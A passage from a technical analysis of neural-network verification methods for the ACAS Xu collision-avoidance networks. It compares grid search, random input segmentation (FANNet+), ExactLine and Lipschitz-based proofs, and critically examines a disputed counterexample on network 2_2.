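probability of a hit = volume of the region / volume of one cell.

For the diamond, this is 0.02 / 0.0625 = 32%. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns* (2022), an industry standard for soil and groundwater surveys, gives the same rule for elliptical patches no longer than the grid spacing.

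The rule fails for longer regions, even those with less volume than a cell, because several points can land in the region at once. A strip of width 0.05 that runs the full height of the square has 80% of the area of a cell, but the grid hits it with a probability of only 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%, and each hit puts four points in the strip.

Shifting all the points together is thus wasteful for some shapes. EPA also describes an "unaligned" grid, which has a separate random point in each cell. For the two toy networks, the chances of finding a violation are:

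| Placement of points | Number of points | Diamond (2% of the square) | Strip (20% of the square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, step 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid with one random shift | 16 | 32% | 80% |
| One random point in each cell | 16 | 32% | 99.8% |
| Independent random points | 16 | 28% | 97% |

ASTM states that a grid is more likely than random points to hit a target at least once. That is true of the diamond but not of the strip, which is parallel to the grid lines. EPA warns about patterns that line up with the grid and gives the example of sampling the air every Monday morning near a plant that always cleans its ducts at that time. The worst case for a shifted grid is a violating region that repeats in the same place in every cell. Either all 16 points then fall in the region or none do, so the chance of finding a violation is the same as with a single random point.

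Repeating the check with new random shifts reduces the chance of missing the diamond. After eight independent shifts, or 128 evaluations, that chance is below 5%.

These percentages are the chances of finding a region that exists. EPA lists a separate question about grid searches, which is how likely a hot spot is to exist when the search found none. Answering it also requires an estimate of how likely a hot spot was before the search, and for a trained network there is usually no good basis for that estimate. A single shifted grid misses the diamond 68% of the time, but that doesn't mean there is a 68% chance that a diamond exists when all 16 points pass.

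## Random input segmentation: fixing most inputs and checking the rest in full

Random input segmentation fixes all but one input at random values and lets the remaining input take any value in its range, so each check covers a whole line through the domain rather than a single grid point. Dividing the fixed inputs' ranges into segments spreads out their random values. With two or more free inputs, each check covers a plane or a higher-dimensional slice.

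### The algorithm step by step

Naseer and colleagues wrote the algorithm for one free input and note that users can adapt it to any number. The user supplies the network, the property, the limits of the domain and a number of segments for each input. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide each input's range into equal segments. If an input ranges from l to u and has k segments, segment j runs from l + (j − 1)(u − l)/k to l + j(u − l)/k.
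2. Make the first input free and all the others fixed.
3. Choose one segment for each fixed input. A set of nested loops, one per fixed input, goes through all the combinations.
4. Draw a random value from each chosen segment.
5. Call the model checker on the slice in which the fixed inputs have these values and the free input has its full range.
6. If the model checker finds a counterexample, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 3 for the next combination.
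7. After the last combination, make the next input free and repeat from step 3.

The algorithm draws new values for every combination, so an input fixed twice in the same segment will almost certainly take two different values. An input's segments matter only while that input is fixed, because a free input keeps its full range. If the domain allows only one value for an input, as P4 does for the intruder's heading, each call that leaves that input free checks a single point.

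If input j has kⱼ segments, the largest possible number of calls is

calls = Σᵢ ∏_{j≠i} kⱼ,

where i is the free input. For d inputs with k segments each, this comes to d × k^(d−1). Four segments per input mean 8 calls for the toy network, 1,280 for a network with five inputs and 2.6 million for one with ten, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

The calls are independent, so they can all run at the same time on separate processor cores. With 1,280 cores, the five-input check would take only as long as its slowest call. The total computation stays the same, however, and each extra input with four segments still multiplies the number of calls by more than four.

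A counterexample in any slice makes the overall answer SAT. If no call finds one but some call reaches its time limit, Naseer and colleagues record a timeout for the whole property instead of NF (no counterexample found), even if all the other calls finished.

### Eight slices through the toy network

Splitting each input of the toy network into four segments gives 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. The property fails in a diamond that spans 0.25 to 0.45 in x₁ and 0.5 to 0.7 in x₂, so the diamond lies within the second segment of x₁ and the third segment of x₂.

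The algorithm first makes x₁ free and draws a value of x₂ from each segment, say 0.11, 0.38, 0.57 and 0.92. At 0.11 and 0.38, x₂ is more than 0.1 away from 0.6, so y is negative along the whole line. At 0.57, the output is

y = 0.07 − |x₁ − 0.35|,

which is positive for x₁ between 0.28 and 0.42. The model checker returns a point in this interval, such as (0.35, 0.57), and the algorithm stops after three calls.

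The third slice hits the diamond if x₂ falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which is 80% of its segment. (These percentages assume that all values in a segment are equally likely.) If it misses, the algorithm later makes x₂ free, and the slice with x₁ in its second segment also has an 80% chance of hitting the diamond. The probability that at least one of the eight slices hits it is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. For eight independent random points, the probability is only 1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%.

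Most of this gain comes from using lines rather than from dividing the inputs into segments. Eight lines at random positions, four in each direction, would find the diamond 83% of the time. The segments help most when the diamond lies within a single segment of each input, as it does here. If segment boundaries ran through the middle of the diamond in both directions, the probability of finding it would be 87%.

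Slices also find the two strips that the 25-point grid missed. Every line along x₁ crosses the vertical strip, so the first call finds it. That call also finds the diagonal strip, because for any x₂ below 0.25, some values of x₁ exceed x₂ by between 0.01 and 0.24. More generally, if a violation depends on only one input, the first slice with that input free will find it, however narrow the strip.

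### Narrow regions in five dimensions

The results are much worse for a small region in five dimensions. Suppose a network has five inputs with four segments each, and the property fails in a box that covers 5% of each input's range and lies within one combination of segments. With the first input free, there are 256 combinations for the other four, and only one of them contains the box. In that slice, all four random values must fall in the fifth of the segment that the box covers, which happens with a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. Each of the five choices of free input gives one such chance, so the 1,280 slices together find the box with a probability of

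1 − (1 − 0.0016)⁵ = 0.8%.

The segments add almost nothing here, since 1,280 lines at completely random positions would also find the box 0.8% of the time. The lines are still about 20 times as likely to find it as the same number of random points, but the probability remains small.

The probability depends mainly on how many inputs must be in a narrow range at once. The table shows what happens if the box covers 5% of the range of some inputs and the full range of the rest:

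| Inputs in which the box is narrow | Found by 1,280 slices | Found by 1,280 random points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 3 | 87% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Inputs that don't affect the violation help the search, because going through their segments produces more random draws of the inputs that do. With two narrow inputs, for example, the algorithm makes 64 attempts at the second while the first is free.

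More segments would also help. If the box contains a whole segment for each fixed input, the random values are certain to hit it. An interval always contains a whole segment if it is at least twice as wide as the segments, so 40 segments per input would guarantee finding any box 5% wide. That takes 40⁴ = 2.56 million calls for a single choice of free input. Fixing the inputs at the midpoints of 20 segments would give the same guarantee with 160,000 calls. Random values are inefficient for ruling out boxes of a known size, but they avoid missing a violation that happens to line up with regularly spaced values.

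### What the answers guarantee

Every violation the algorithm reports is real, because every slice is part of the original domain. But the algorithm never returns UNSAT, because finding no counterexample in a slice proves the property only on that slice. Naseer states in the thesis that violations may remain in the rest of the domain. When the slices are lines, which have no volume, even a million of them cover none of the domain's volume.

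Naseer and colleagues describe the method as "divide-and-conquer", which typically means that the answers for the parts combine into an answer for the whole. Here, a single SAT result answers the whole question, but 1,280 proofs on 1,280 slices do not, because each call covers only one value from each fixed input's segment instead of the full segment.

The paper contrasts this kind of incompleteness with the kind that comes from over-approximation, which can produce false alarms. The toy network's true minimum is y = −1.15, at the corner (1, 0), so the property "y is at least −1.5" holds. A simple over-approximating method calculates the range of each hidden neuron separately. The two neurons for x₁ can reach 0.65 and 0.35, and the two for x₂ can reach 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting all four maxima from 0.1 gives a lower bound of −1.9, which is too low to prove the property. The true minimum is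 higher because only one neuron of each pair can be positive at a time, which the method doesn't take into account. Random input segmentation would never report a violation of this property, since no input violates it.

The over-approximating method does better, however, on the original property, that y is at most 0. It can't miss the violation, because its upper bound, here 0.1, is never below the true maximum. Checking the eight slices misses the violation 4% of the time.

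The method of Naseer and colleagues raises no false alarms, as they say, but it can miss violations, which is not clearly better for a safety check. A false alarm takes time to investigate or to rule out with a more precise analysis, while a network with a missed violation may go into service. An over-approximating method can also prove many properties outright, which random input segmentation can't do unless every input is free.

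### When the method is "optimal"

Naseer and colleagues state that random input segmentation is optimal for verification with FANNet+ if and only if

Iⁿ > Mⁿ × I! / (M! M′!),

where I is the number of inputs, M the number of free inputs, M′ the number of fixed inputs and n the number of "noise options". The fraction is the number of ways to choose the free inputs. The paper gives no derivation, but the condition appears to compare the combinations of values in a full check with those in all the slices.

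With five inputs and one free, the condition becomes 5ⁿ > 5, which holds for every n above 1. With two free inputs it holds from n = 3, with three from n = 5, and with four from n = 8. Because the condition nearly always holds, it is of little use for deciding when to apply the method.

The base and the exponent are probably the wrong way round. If each of I inputs can take n values, there are n^I combinations, not Iⁿ. The same paper puts the number of inputs in the exponent elsewhere, where 21 noise values on each of M inputs give 21^M noise options. Swapping the base and exponent gives n^I > n^M × I!/(M! M′!). With five inputs, this holds from n = 2 for one free input, n = 3 for two, n = 4 for three and n = 6 for four, so it is hardly more selective.

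Both versions also leave out the number of segments, which determines how many slices there are. With k segments per input, the comparison should be

n^I > n^M × k^(I−M) × I! / (M! M′!).

For five inputs, one free input and four segments, this requires n to be at least 6. With n = 6, the full check has 7,776 combinations and the slices have 7,680.

Even this version doesn't show that the method is optimal. Slices can involve fewer combinations than a full check because they skip most of the domain, and checking a single point would involve even fewer. The number of combinations also doesn't determine how long a call takes, because the ACAS Xu inputs are continuous and FANNet+ represents the free input symbolically. Naseer's thesis describes the same algorithm without the condition.

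### Solving a slice exactly when one input is free

A call takes less computation when the network is easier to analyse along a line, as ReLU networks usually are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which divides a line into pieces so that the network is linear on each one. The result describes the network's output at every point on the line.

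ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time, starting from the two ends of the line. Multiplying by weights and adding biases turns a straight line into another straight line (or a single point), so this step creates no new pieces. A ReLU can create a new piece only where its neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. Along a straight line the sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If the sum is a at one end and b at the other, and a and b have opposite signs, the crossing is a fraction −a/(b − a) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at all these crossings, then repeats the process on each piece in the next layer.

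Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network that assesses loan applicants by age and income. The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. One neuron's weighted sum rises from −1 to 2, so it switches on a third of the way along. The other neuron's sum falls from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two points divide the line into three pieces, and within each piece a single linear formula gives the output for every applicant.

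P1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500. The score is linear on each piece, so its maximum is at one of the two ends, and it is enough to evaluate the ends. P2 to P4 fail only where the clear-of-conflict score is the highest or the lowest of the five, which requires four comparisons to hold at once. Each comparison holds on an interval of the piece, possibly an empty one, and there is a counterexample if all four intervals share a point. On the toy network, a line along x₁ has two pieces, which meet at x₁ = 0.35, so three evaluations are enough to check the slice.

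The number of pieces could in principle be huge. A layer of 50 neurons can cut each piece into at most 51, so six such layers could produce up to 51⁶, or about 18 billion. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four neurons per layer whose output has 4^L pieces after L layers. With six layers, that is 4,096 pieces from 24 neurons. For a fixed number of layers, however, ExactLine takes polynomial time.

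Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that for networks with random weights and biases, the average number of pieces along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the pieces along lines through the training examples. The count started close to the number of neurons and stayed near that value throughout training, falling slightly early on and then recovering. Networks with exponentially many pieces seem to depend on very precise weights. A network with 3n + 4 neurons can produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, but slight random changes to its weights and biases destroy most of the pattern.

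If the same holds for the ACAS Xu networks, a line through one of them has about 300 pieces, and probably fewer within a small domain such as that of P3. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that lines from a black image to a test image averaged about 2,600 to 14,000 pieces in three larger image-recognition networks. ExactLine often finished within seconds, even on networks with over 60,000 neurons.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied ExactLine to an ACAS Xu network. In a head-on encounter, they varied the distance to the intruder and found a range where the network advised "strong left" inside a longer range where it advised "weak left". A plot based on sampled points missed the "strong left" range. A denser sample would have found it, but they point out that it isn't clear in advance how dense the sample has to be. By combining many lines, they also found a region behind the aircraft where an intruder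 on the left could cause the network to advise a weak left turn towards the intruder.

They suggested searching for counterexamples along lines before running a slower complete verifier. Random input segmentation, which Naseer and colleagues proposed four years later, is close to this when only one input is free. But FANNet+ gives each slice to a general-purpose model checker, and a method designed for lines would probably be much faster.

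The number of pieces also allows a fairer comparison with random points, because it determines how many network evaluations a slice takes. With 300 pieces, a slice takes about 300 evaluations, so 1,280 slices take about as many as 385,000 random points. That many points would find the five-dimensional box 11% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the slices. The box covers a twentieth of the free input's range, so a slice is about as likely to find it as 20 points are, but takes as many evaluations as 300. On this estimate, slices are the more efficient way to search only if the violating region is narrower than about 1/300 of the free input's range. Slices do better on the toy network because it has so few pieces. Its eight slices take 24 evaluations and find the diamond 96% of the time, compared with 38% for 24 random points.

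### Freeing more inputs

Each additional free input is one fewer that has to take the right value by chance. It also reduces the number of slices, because fewer inputs have segments to go through. If M of the d inputs are free and each input has k segments, the number of calls is

d! / (M! (d − M)!) × k^(d−M).

The difficulty is that each call becomes harder. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives a formula for the largest number of linear pieces that one hidden layer can produce. For 50 neurons and M free inputs, it is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(50, 0) to C(50, M). The table applies both formulas to the example with five inputs, four segments each and a violating box 5% wide in every input:

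| Free inputs | Calls | Chance of finding the box | Maximum pieces per slice after the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 0.8% | 51 |
| 2 | 640 | 8% | 1,276 |
| 3 | 160 | 34% | 20,876 |
| 4 | 20 | 67% | 251,176 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 2,369,936 |

The later layers cut these pieces further. Hanin and Rolnick suggest, without proof, that the total number of pieces is roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of free inputs. For 300 neurons, this gives 300 pieces with one free input, 90,000 with two and 27 million with three. A second free input halves the number of calls but gives each slice 300 times as many pieces, so the total number of pieces rises by a factor of 150, while the chance of finding the box rises only by a factor of about ten.

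These figures overstate the work for a solver that can rule out many pieces at once, as Reluplex does by keeping limits on each neuron. The work still clearly grows with the number of free inputs, which agrees with the result of Froese and colleagues that the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent of the worst-case running time. Sotoudeh and Thakur face the same trade-off and give up dimensions to get an analysis that is both exact and fast. With all five inputs free, one call would cover the whole domain and could return UNSAT, but that is the full check the method was designed to avoid.

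Choosing the free inputs carefully may be more useful than freeing more of them. If a violation depends on only three of the five inputs, checking any slice with those three free will find it, whatever values the other two are fixed at. An engineer who suspects that a fault depends on the distance and the two angles could free those three inputs first and fix both speeds. The published algorithm tries the inputs in the order they are listed.

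## What the two methods found on the ACAS Xu networks

Naseer and colleagues used coarse-grain verification and then random input segmentation to check properties P1 to P4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 problems in total. They ran the nuXmv model checker on a 3.5 GHz Intel Core i9 processor with a time limit of two hours. The original FANNet could not check these properties even in 24 hours.

They also ran Reluplex and Marabou, a later verifier by Guy Katz and others, on the 180 problems with the same time limit. Both ran inside a virtual machine, and Naseer and colleagues say they were comparing results, not speed. Speed still affects the results, because a slower tool reaches the time limit more often.

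### The grid found nothing

Coarse-grain verification took a few seconds for each property on each network and found no counterexamples. Naseer and colleagues list the step sizes but not the number of grid points. The table gives that number for three of the properties, calculated on the assumption that the grid starts at the lower limit of each input and that property 7 supplies the missing limits.

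| Input | Step for P1 and P2 | Values | Step for P4 | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Angle to intruder (rad) | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Intruder's heading (rad) | 1 | 7 | none (always 0) | 1 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 500 | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 500 | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| Grid points | | 49 | | 2 |

For P2, the distance ranges from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, so a step of 10,000 feet leaves only the lower limit. The same happens with both speeds. All 49 points therefore differ only in the two angles, with an ownship speed of 1,145 feet per second and a stationary intruder. Testing these points can't reveal a violation that requires a moving intruder, however large the violating region is.

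For P4, the grid has just two points, which differ only in whether the intruder is 0.06 radians to one side or 0.04 radians to the other.

Naseer and colleagues say no counterexamples were found because the violating regions on these networks are not large. The grid provides little evidence for this. Reluplex found violations of P2 on 40 networks. If P2 failed on 1% of the domain of each, 49 random points per network would produce about 20 counterexamples in total. Finding none could mean that violations are much rarer than 1%, or that they mostly occur at distances and speeds that the grid does not include.

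The step size for P3, 10⁻⁹ for every input, is puzzling. It gives about 3 × 10¹¹ values for the distance alone and about 8 × 10⁴⁹ grid points in total. At a million evaluations per second, checking them would take more than 10³⁶ years rather than a few seconds.

This step size appears without explanation in the workshop paper, its extended version and Naseer's thesis. It may be a misprint. A step of 10⁹ would exceed every range and leave a single grid point, which would fit the reported time, but this is only a guess.

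### How many slices each property needed

For random input segmentation, Naseer and colleagues divided the inputs into between one and four segments each. With one free input at a time, as in the published algorithm, this gives the following numbers of calls to the model checker:

| Input | P1 and P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Angle to intruder | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Intruder's heading | 4 | 2 | 1 |
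| Ownship speed | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Intruder speed | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Calls | 352 | 352 | 224 |

For P2, there are 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 slices with the distance free, 48 with each of the two angles free and 96 with each of the two speeds free, for a total of 352. For P4, the 96 calls that leave the intruder's heading free each check a single point, so only 128 of the 224 calls check a line.

These slices explore the domain of P2 much better than the grid does. In 256 of them both angles are fixed, which gives 256 random pairs of angles, compared with 49 on the grid. The other 96 slices sweep one angle through a full circle. The distance and the speeds also vary, since each is either free or drawn at random.

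Naseer and colleagues do not specify whether the two-hour limit applied to each slice or to all the slices of a problem together, or how many slices ran at once. If 352 slices shared the two hours and ran one after another, the limit was tight, at about 20 seconds per slice.

A faster method for lines would probably have finished well within the two-hour limit. If a line through an ACAS Xu network has about 300 linear pieces, as the results of Hanin and Rolnick suggest, checking all 352 slices takes about 106,000 network evaluations. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured on a similar network, these would take about a twentieth of a second. Finding the ends of the pieces would add some time, but far less than two hours. The timeouts therefore probably came from how nuXmv handles a network rather than from the difficulty of the slices.

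### Results for each property

The appendix of the paper lists every result. Counting them gives these totals for the 45 networks (NF is short for "no counterexample found"):

| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ with random input segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 21 UNSAT, 24 timeouts | 28 UNSAT, 17 timeouts | 45 timeouts |
| P2 | 40 SAT, 2 UNSAT, 3 timeouts | 34 SAT, 1 UNSAT, 10 timeouts | 34 SAT, 11 timeouts |
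| P3 | 3 SAT, 42 UNSAT | 3 SAT, 42 UNSAT | 3 SAT, 2 NF, 40 timeouts |
| P4 | 3 SAT, 42 UNSAT | 3 SAT, 42 UNSAT | 4 SAT, 31 NF, 10 timeouts |

FANNet+ timed out on 106 of the 180 problems, compared with 27 for each of the other tools. Naseer and colleagues say FANNet+ works on networks with about 80 times as many parameters as FANNet could handle. That is true for finding violations, which FANNet+ often did on these networks, but it usually ran out of time when there was no violation to find.

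P1 is the clearest example. Katz and colleagues, who allowed more time, had already proved it on 41 of the 45 networks. On at least those 41, the search could end only by completing all 352 slices, which it never did within the two-hour limit. The limit also affected Reluplex, which proved P1 on only 21 networks here.

On P2, FANNet+ and Marabou found violations on the same number of networks. FANNet+ found them on 1_4, 2_9 and 4_1, where Marabou timed out, and Marabou found them on 1_5, 1_6 and 5_3, where FANNet+ timed out. Reluplex found violations on every network where either of them did, and on three more.

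FANNet+ timed out on six networks where Reluplex found a violation of P2: 1_3, 1_5, 1_6, 1_7, 3_2 and 5_3. The summary in the appendix is therefore wrong that FANNet+ found a counterexample within the time limit whenever Reluplex or Marabou did. The main text correctly makes an exception for timeouts.

Four of the six networks where FANNet+ missed violations are in the group used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict (the networks whose names start with 1). Reluplex found violations on six of the nine networks in this group, and FANNet+ found them on two of those six. In the other groups, FANNet+ found violations on 32 of the 34 networks where Reluplex did. FANNet+ probably did worse in the first group because violations are rarer there, as the networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory favours clear of conflict. If so, the search did well where the violating regions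 were large and poorly where they were small. The paper doesn't report the sizes of these regions, so this explanation is untested.

The dedicated verifiers easily solved all 90 problems for P3 and P4. According to both tools, the two properties hold on every network except 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, and FANNet+ found the violations on all three. Of the other 42 networks, it completed its search on only 2 for P3 but on 31 for P4. Part of this gap may be because P4 has fewer lines to check (128 instead of 352) and a narrower range of intruder speeds.

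The 33 NF results all agree with UNSAT answers from both verifiers. This is reassuring, but the experiment can't show how often a completed search misses a violation, which a user would need to know to interpret an NF result. Reluplex found violations in 46 problems. FANNet+ found one in 40 of these and timed out on the other six, so there was no problem with a known violation on which it completed all its slices and found nothing.

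### The disputed counterexample on network 2_2

FANNet+ returned SAT for P4 on network 2_2, where both Reluplex and Marabou returned UNSAT. If FANNet+ is right, a method that checks only part of the domain found an error in two verifiers designed to cover all of it. Naseer and colleagues conclude that FANNet+ is right and report confirming its counterexample with Maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou.

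The printed counterexample does not support this conclusion:

| Input | Printed value | Limits in P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 1,600 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder (rad) | 3 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading (rad) | 0 | 0 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 1,100 | at least 1,000 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 720 | 700 to 800 |

The angle is 50 times the upper limit, so the point lies outside the domain. No network output there can violate P4.

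The point in the printed example also describes a different situation from P4. When the angle is measured from the ownship's heading, as in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), 3 radians is about 172 degrees, which puts the slower aircraft almost directly behind the ownship. The ownship is pulling away from it by 380 feet every second, so clear of conflict is a sensible advisory. In P4, the slower aircraft is in front, and the same advisory would be dangerous because at these speeds the ownship would close a gap of 1,600 feet in about four seconds.

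The confirmation with Maraboupy doesn't resolve the problem, because running the network on the printed point would show that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score there, but not that the point is in the domain. A check that included the limits on the angle would have rejected the point. The rules of the 2026 verification competition would reject it too.

Several errors could have produced this result:

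- **A misprint.** The model checker may have found a valid point that the authors copied incorrectly. If the angle were 3 degrees, for example, it would equal about 0.052 radians and lie within the limits. But the paper uses radians everywhere else.
- **Wrong limits in the model.** FANNet+ rescales each input before passing it to the network. A mistake in the rescaling or in the limits for this one problem could have let the model checker search outside the domain.
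- **A wrong output layer.** The published pseudocode applies the ReLU to every layer, including the output layer, although the text states that the output layer has none. This would turn all negative scores into zeros. P4 requires some other score to be lower than the clear-of-conflict score, so it would appear to fail wherever that score was zero or negative before the ReLU. The program may not follow the pseudocode, however, and the 31 NF results on P4 make such a general error less likely.
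- **Rounding in the other tools.** Rounding could in principle have led Reluplex to a wrong UNSAT. But it can't explain an angle of 3 radians, and the paper doesn't give the five scores, which would show whether the result was close.

The agreement between Reluplex and Marabou is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tools, because Katz led the work on both. A method built on different principles would be a better check. One candidate is the method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which determines exactly which outputs a network can produce from a given input domain. The paper also tests the method on the ACAS Xu networks and compares it with Reluplex and Marabou.

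The current evidence favours UNSAT on network 2_2. Naseer's 2024 thesis repeats the original claim, with the same limits of ±0.06 for the angle. Excluding this case, FANNet+ found violations only on problems where Reluplex had also found one.

### Missing comparisons

Random input segmentation draws new values each time it runs, so the same problem can end in SAT on one run and in NF or a timeout on another. Naseer and colleagues report one result per problem and don't mention repeating any runs with different random seeds. We can't tell from a single success on P2 whether the search would succeed on that network nearly every time or only half the time. The paper also doesn't report how many slices were checked before each counterexample was found, which would help because a search that usually succeeds within the first few slices is likely to be reliable.

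The more important omission is a simple baseline. Random input segmentation only looks for counterexamples, while Reluplex and Marabou also try to prove the property, which is harder. A fairer comparison would be with another method that only looks for counterexamples, such as random testing or a search guided by an optimizer. At a million evaluations per second, random testing could try 7.2 billion points in two hours, which would give it a more than 99.9% chance of finding a violating region that covers only a billionth of the domain.

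*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a method of this kind and tests it on the ACAS Xu networks. The method expresses each property as an optimization problem for one of the network's outputs and draws 150 random samples per round, 30 for each input. If a round produces no counterexample, it changes the random seed and tries again until it finds one or runs out of time. It found counterexamples to property 7 on network 1_9 and to property 8 on network 2_9, and the verifier nnenum also judged both cases unsafe. Sampling can find violations even in a domain as large as property 7's.

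A direct comparison on P2 with the same networks, hardware and time limit is still needed. The most informative problems would be the six where Reluplex found a violation and FANNet+ timed out. If testing random points revealed those violations within seconds, there would be little reason to search for them by running nuXmv on slices. If it revealed none after two hours, the violating regions would have to be extremely small, and FANNet+'s timeouts would be more understandable.

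## When a finite grid can prove a property

Even if every point on a grid passes, the property can fail between the points. Proving it for all inputs takes either more knowledge about the network or a change to the system around it. One option is to prove a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Another is to round every input to a grid point before it reaches the network. A third is to divide the input space into tiles and bound the network's output over each whole tile.

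### A limit on how fast the output changes

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. We measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in each input, so (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) are 0.3 apart. The toy network has L = 1 by this measure, because changing either input changes y by at most the same amount.

Suppose the property is that y is at most 0, and at some grid point y = −m, a margin of m. At distance r from that point, y is at most −m + Lr, which is at most 0 when r ≤ m/L. A single evaluation therefore proves the property for every input within m/L of the grid point.

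To cover the whole domain, we cut it into cells and evaluate the network at the centre of each. With a 4 by 4 grid on the toy network's square, each cell is 0.25 wide, and its corners are 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 from its centre. A centre therefore proves its cell if y is −0.25 or lower. The outputs at the 16 centres are:

| | x₁ = 0.125 | x₁ = 0.375 | x₁ = 0.625 | x₁ = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0.875 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.7 |
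| x₂ = 0.625 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| x₂ = 0.375 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.4 | −0.65 |
| x₂ = 0.125 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.65 | −0.9 |

This proves the property for 11 cells and leaves five unproven. One of the five has a counterexample at its centre, (0.375, 0.625), so the property is false for the whole square. The other four are undecided. If we cut each into four smaller cells, the required margin falls to 0.125, and 14 of the 16 smaller cells pass.

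The last two touch the tips of the diamond, where y is exactly 0. The property holds in both, but further splitting will never finish the proof, because the cell that contains the tip always has too small a margin at its centre. The method can only prove a property that holds with some margin.

That room also determines how many points a uniform grid needs. Suppose each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1 and the property holds everywhere with a margin of at least m. With k cells per input, a corner is d/(2k) from the centre, so we need Ld/(2k) ≤ m. The number of points is therefore

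N = kᵈ, where k = Ld/(2m), rounded up.

For the toy network, the property "y is at most 0.15" holds with a margin of 0.05, so a grid of 20 × 20 = 400 points is enough to prove it. A network with five inputs and the same L and m needs 50⁵, or about 312 million points, which takes about five minutes at a million evaluations per second. The number of inputs appears in both the base and the exponent, so the number of points grows even faster than it does for a grid with a fixed step.

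This argument is well established. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses it to bound the gap between the lowest output on a grid and the true minimum. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of safety proofs for learned controllers, describes versions with fixed and adaptive grids and notes as a main drawback that the number of grid points grows with dimension.

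The inputs to networks like ACAS Xu have different units, and a change of one foot should not count as much as a change of one radian. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) gives each coordinate its own weight in the distance, partly because this allows tighter values of L. Most ACAS Xu properties also compare two scores. If each score changes by at most L per unit of distance, their difference can change by up to 2L, so the same margin covers only half the distance.

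### Why a loose estimate of L is expensive

The proof is valid for any L that is at least as large as the true constant. The simplest way to find such an L is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In the toy network, a change in x₁ alters the weighted sums of two hidden neurons, so the first layer can double a distance. The output layer adds no stretching, so the bound is L = 2. The true constant is 1 because only one neuron of each pair is on at a time, and multiplying the factors doesn't account for this.

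With L = 2, a centre needs a margin of 0.5 to prove its cell, so only five of the 16 cells pass, instead of 11. An estimate of L that is c times too high multiplies the number of points a uniform grid needs by about cᵈ. For the five-input network above, an estimate ten times too high would lengthen a five-minute check to about a year.

Real estimates can be this loose. Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), computed exact constants for small networks and compared them with faster estimates. Their method describes both the network and its slopes in a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The table shows the average errors on two kinds of network, one that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s and one with ten inputs trained on synthetic data:

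| Method | Digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers' factors | 213% too high | 997% too high |
| LipSDP | 114% too high | 39% too high |
| Largest slope at random points | 42% too low | 33% too low |

On the ten-input network, the multiplied bound is 11 times the true Lipschitz constant, so a uniform grid based on it would need about 25 billion times as many points as one based on the true constant. With the LipSDP bound, the grid would need about 27 times as many. The exact method avoids these extra points, but it took about 39 seconds per network and its running time is exponential in the worst case.

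An estimate of L that is too low is worse, because it makes the proof invalid. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that picks each new test point where the output could still be lowest, given the current estimate of L. This needs fewer points than a uniform grid. But the method estimates L by multiplying the steepest slope between tested points by a safety factor above 1. A steep spike between those points would make the estimate too low, and the proof is supposed to rule out such spikes.

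Finding L exactly is about as hard as verifying the network. Virmaux and Scaman, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues showed that with two or more hidden layers, even approximating L to within a constant factor is hard, and that the number of inputs must again appear in the exponent of the running time.

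The problem can also be hard for networks with few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the Lipschitz constant of a deep network with a single input to within a factor of 22/21.

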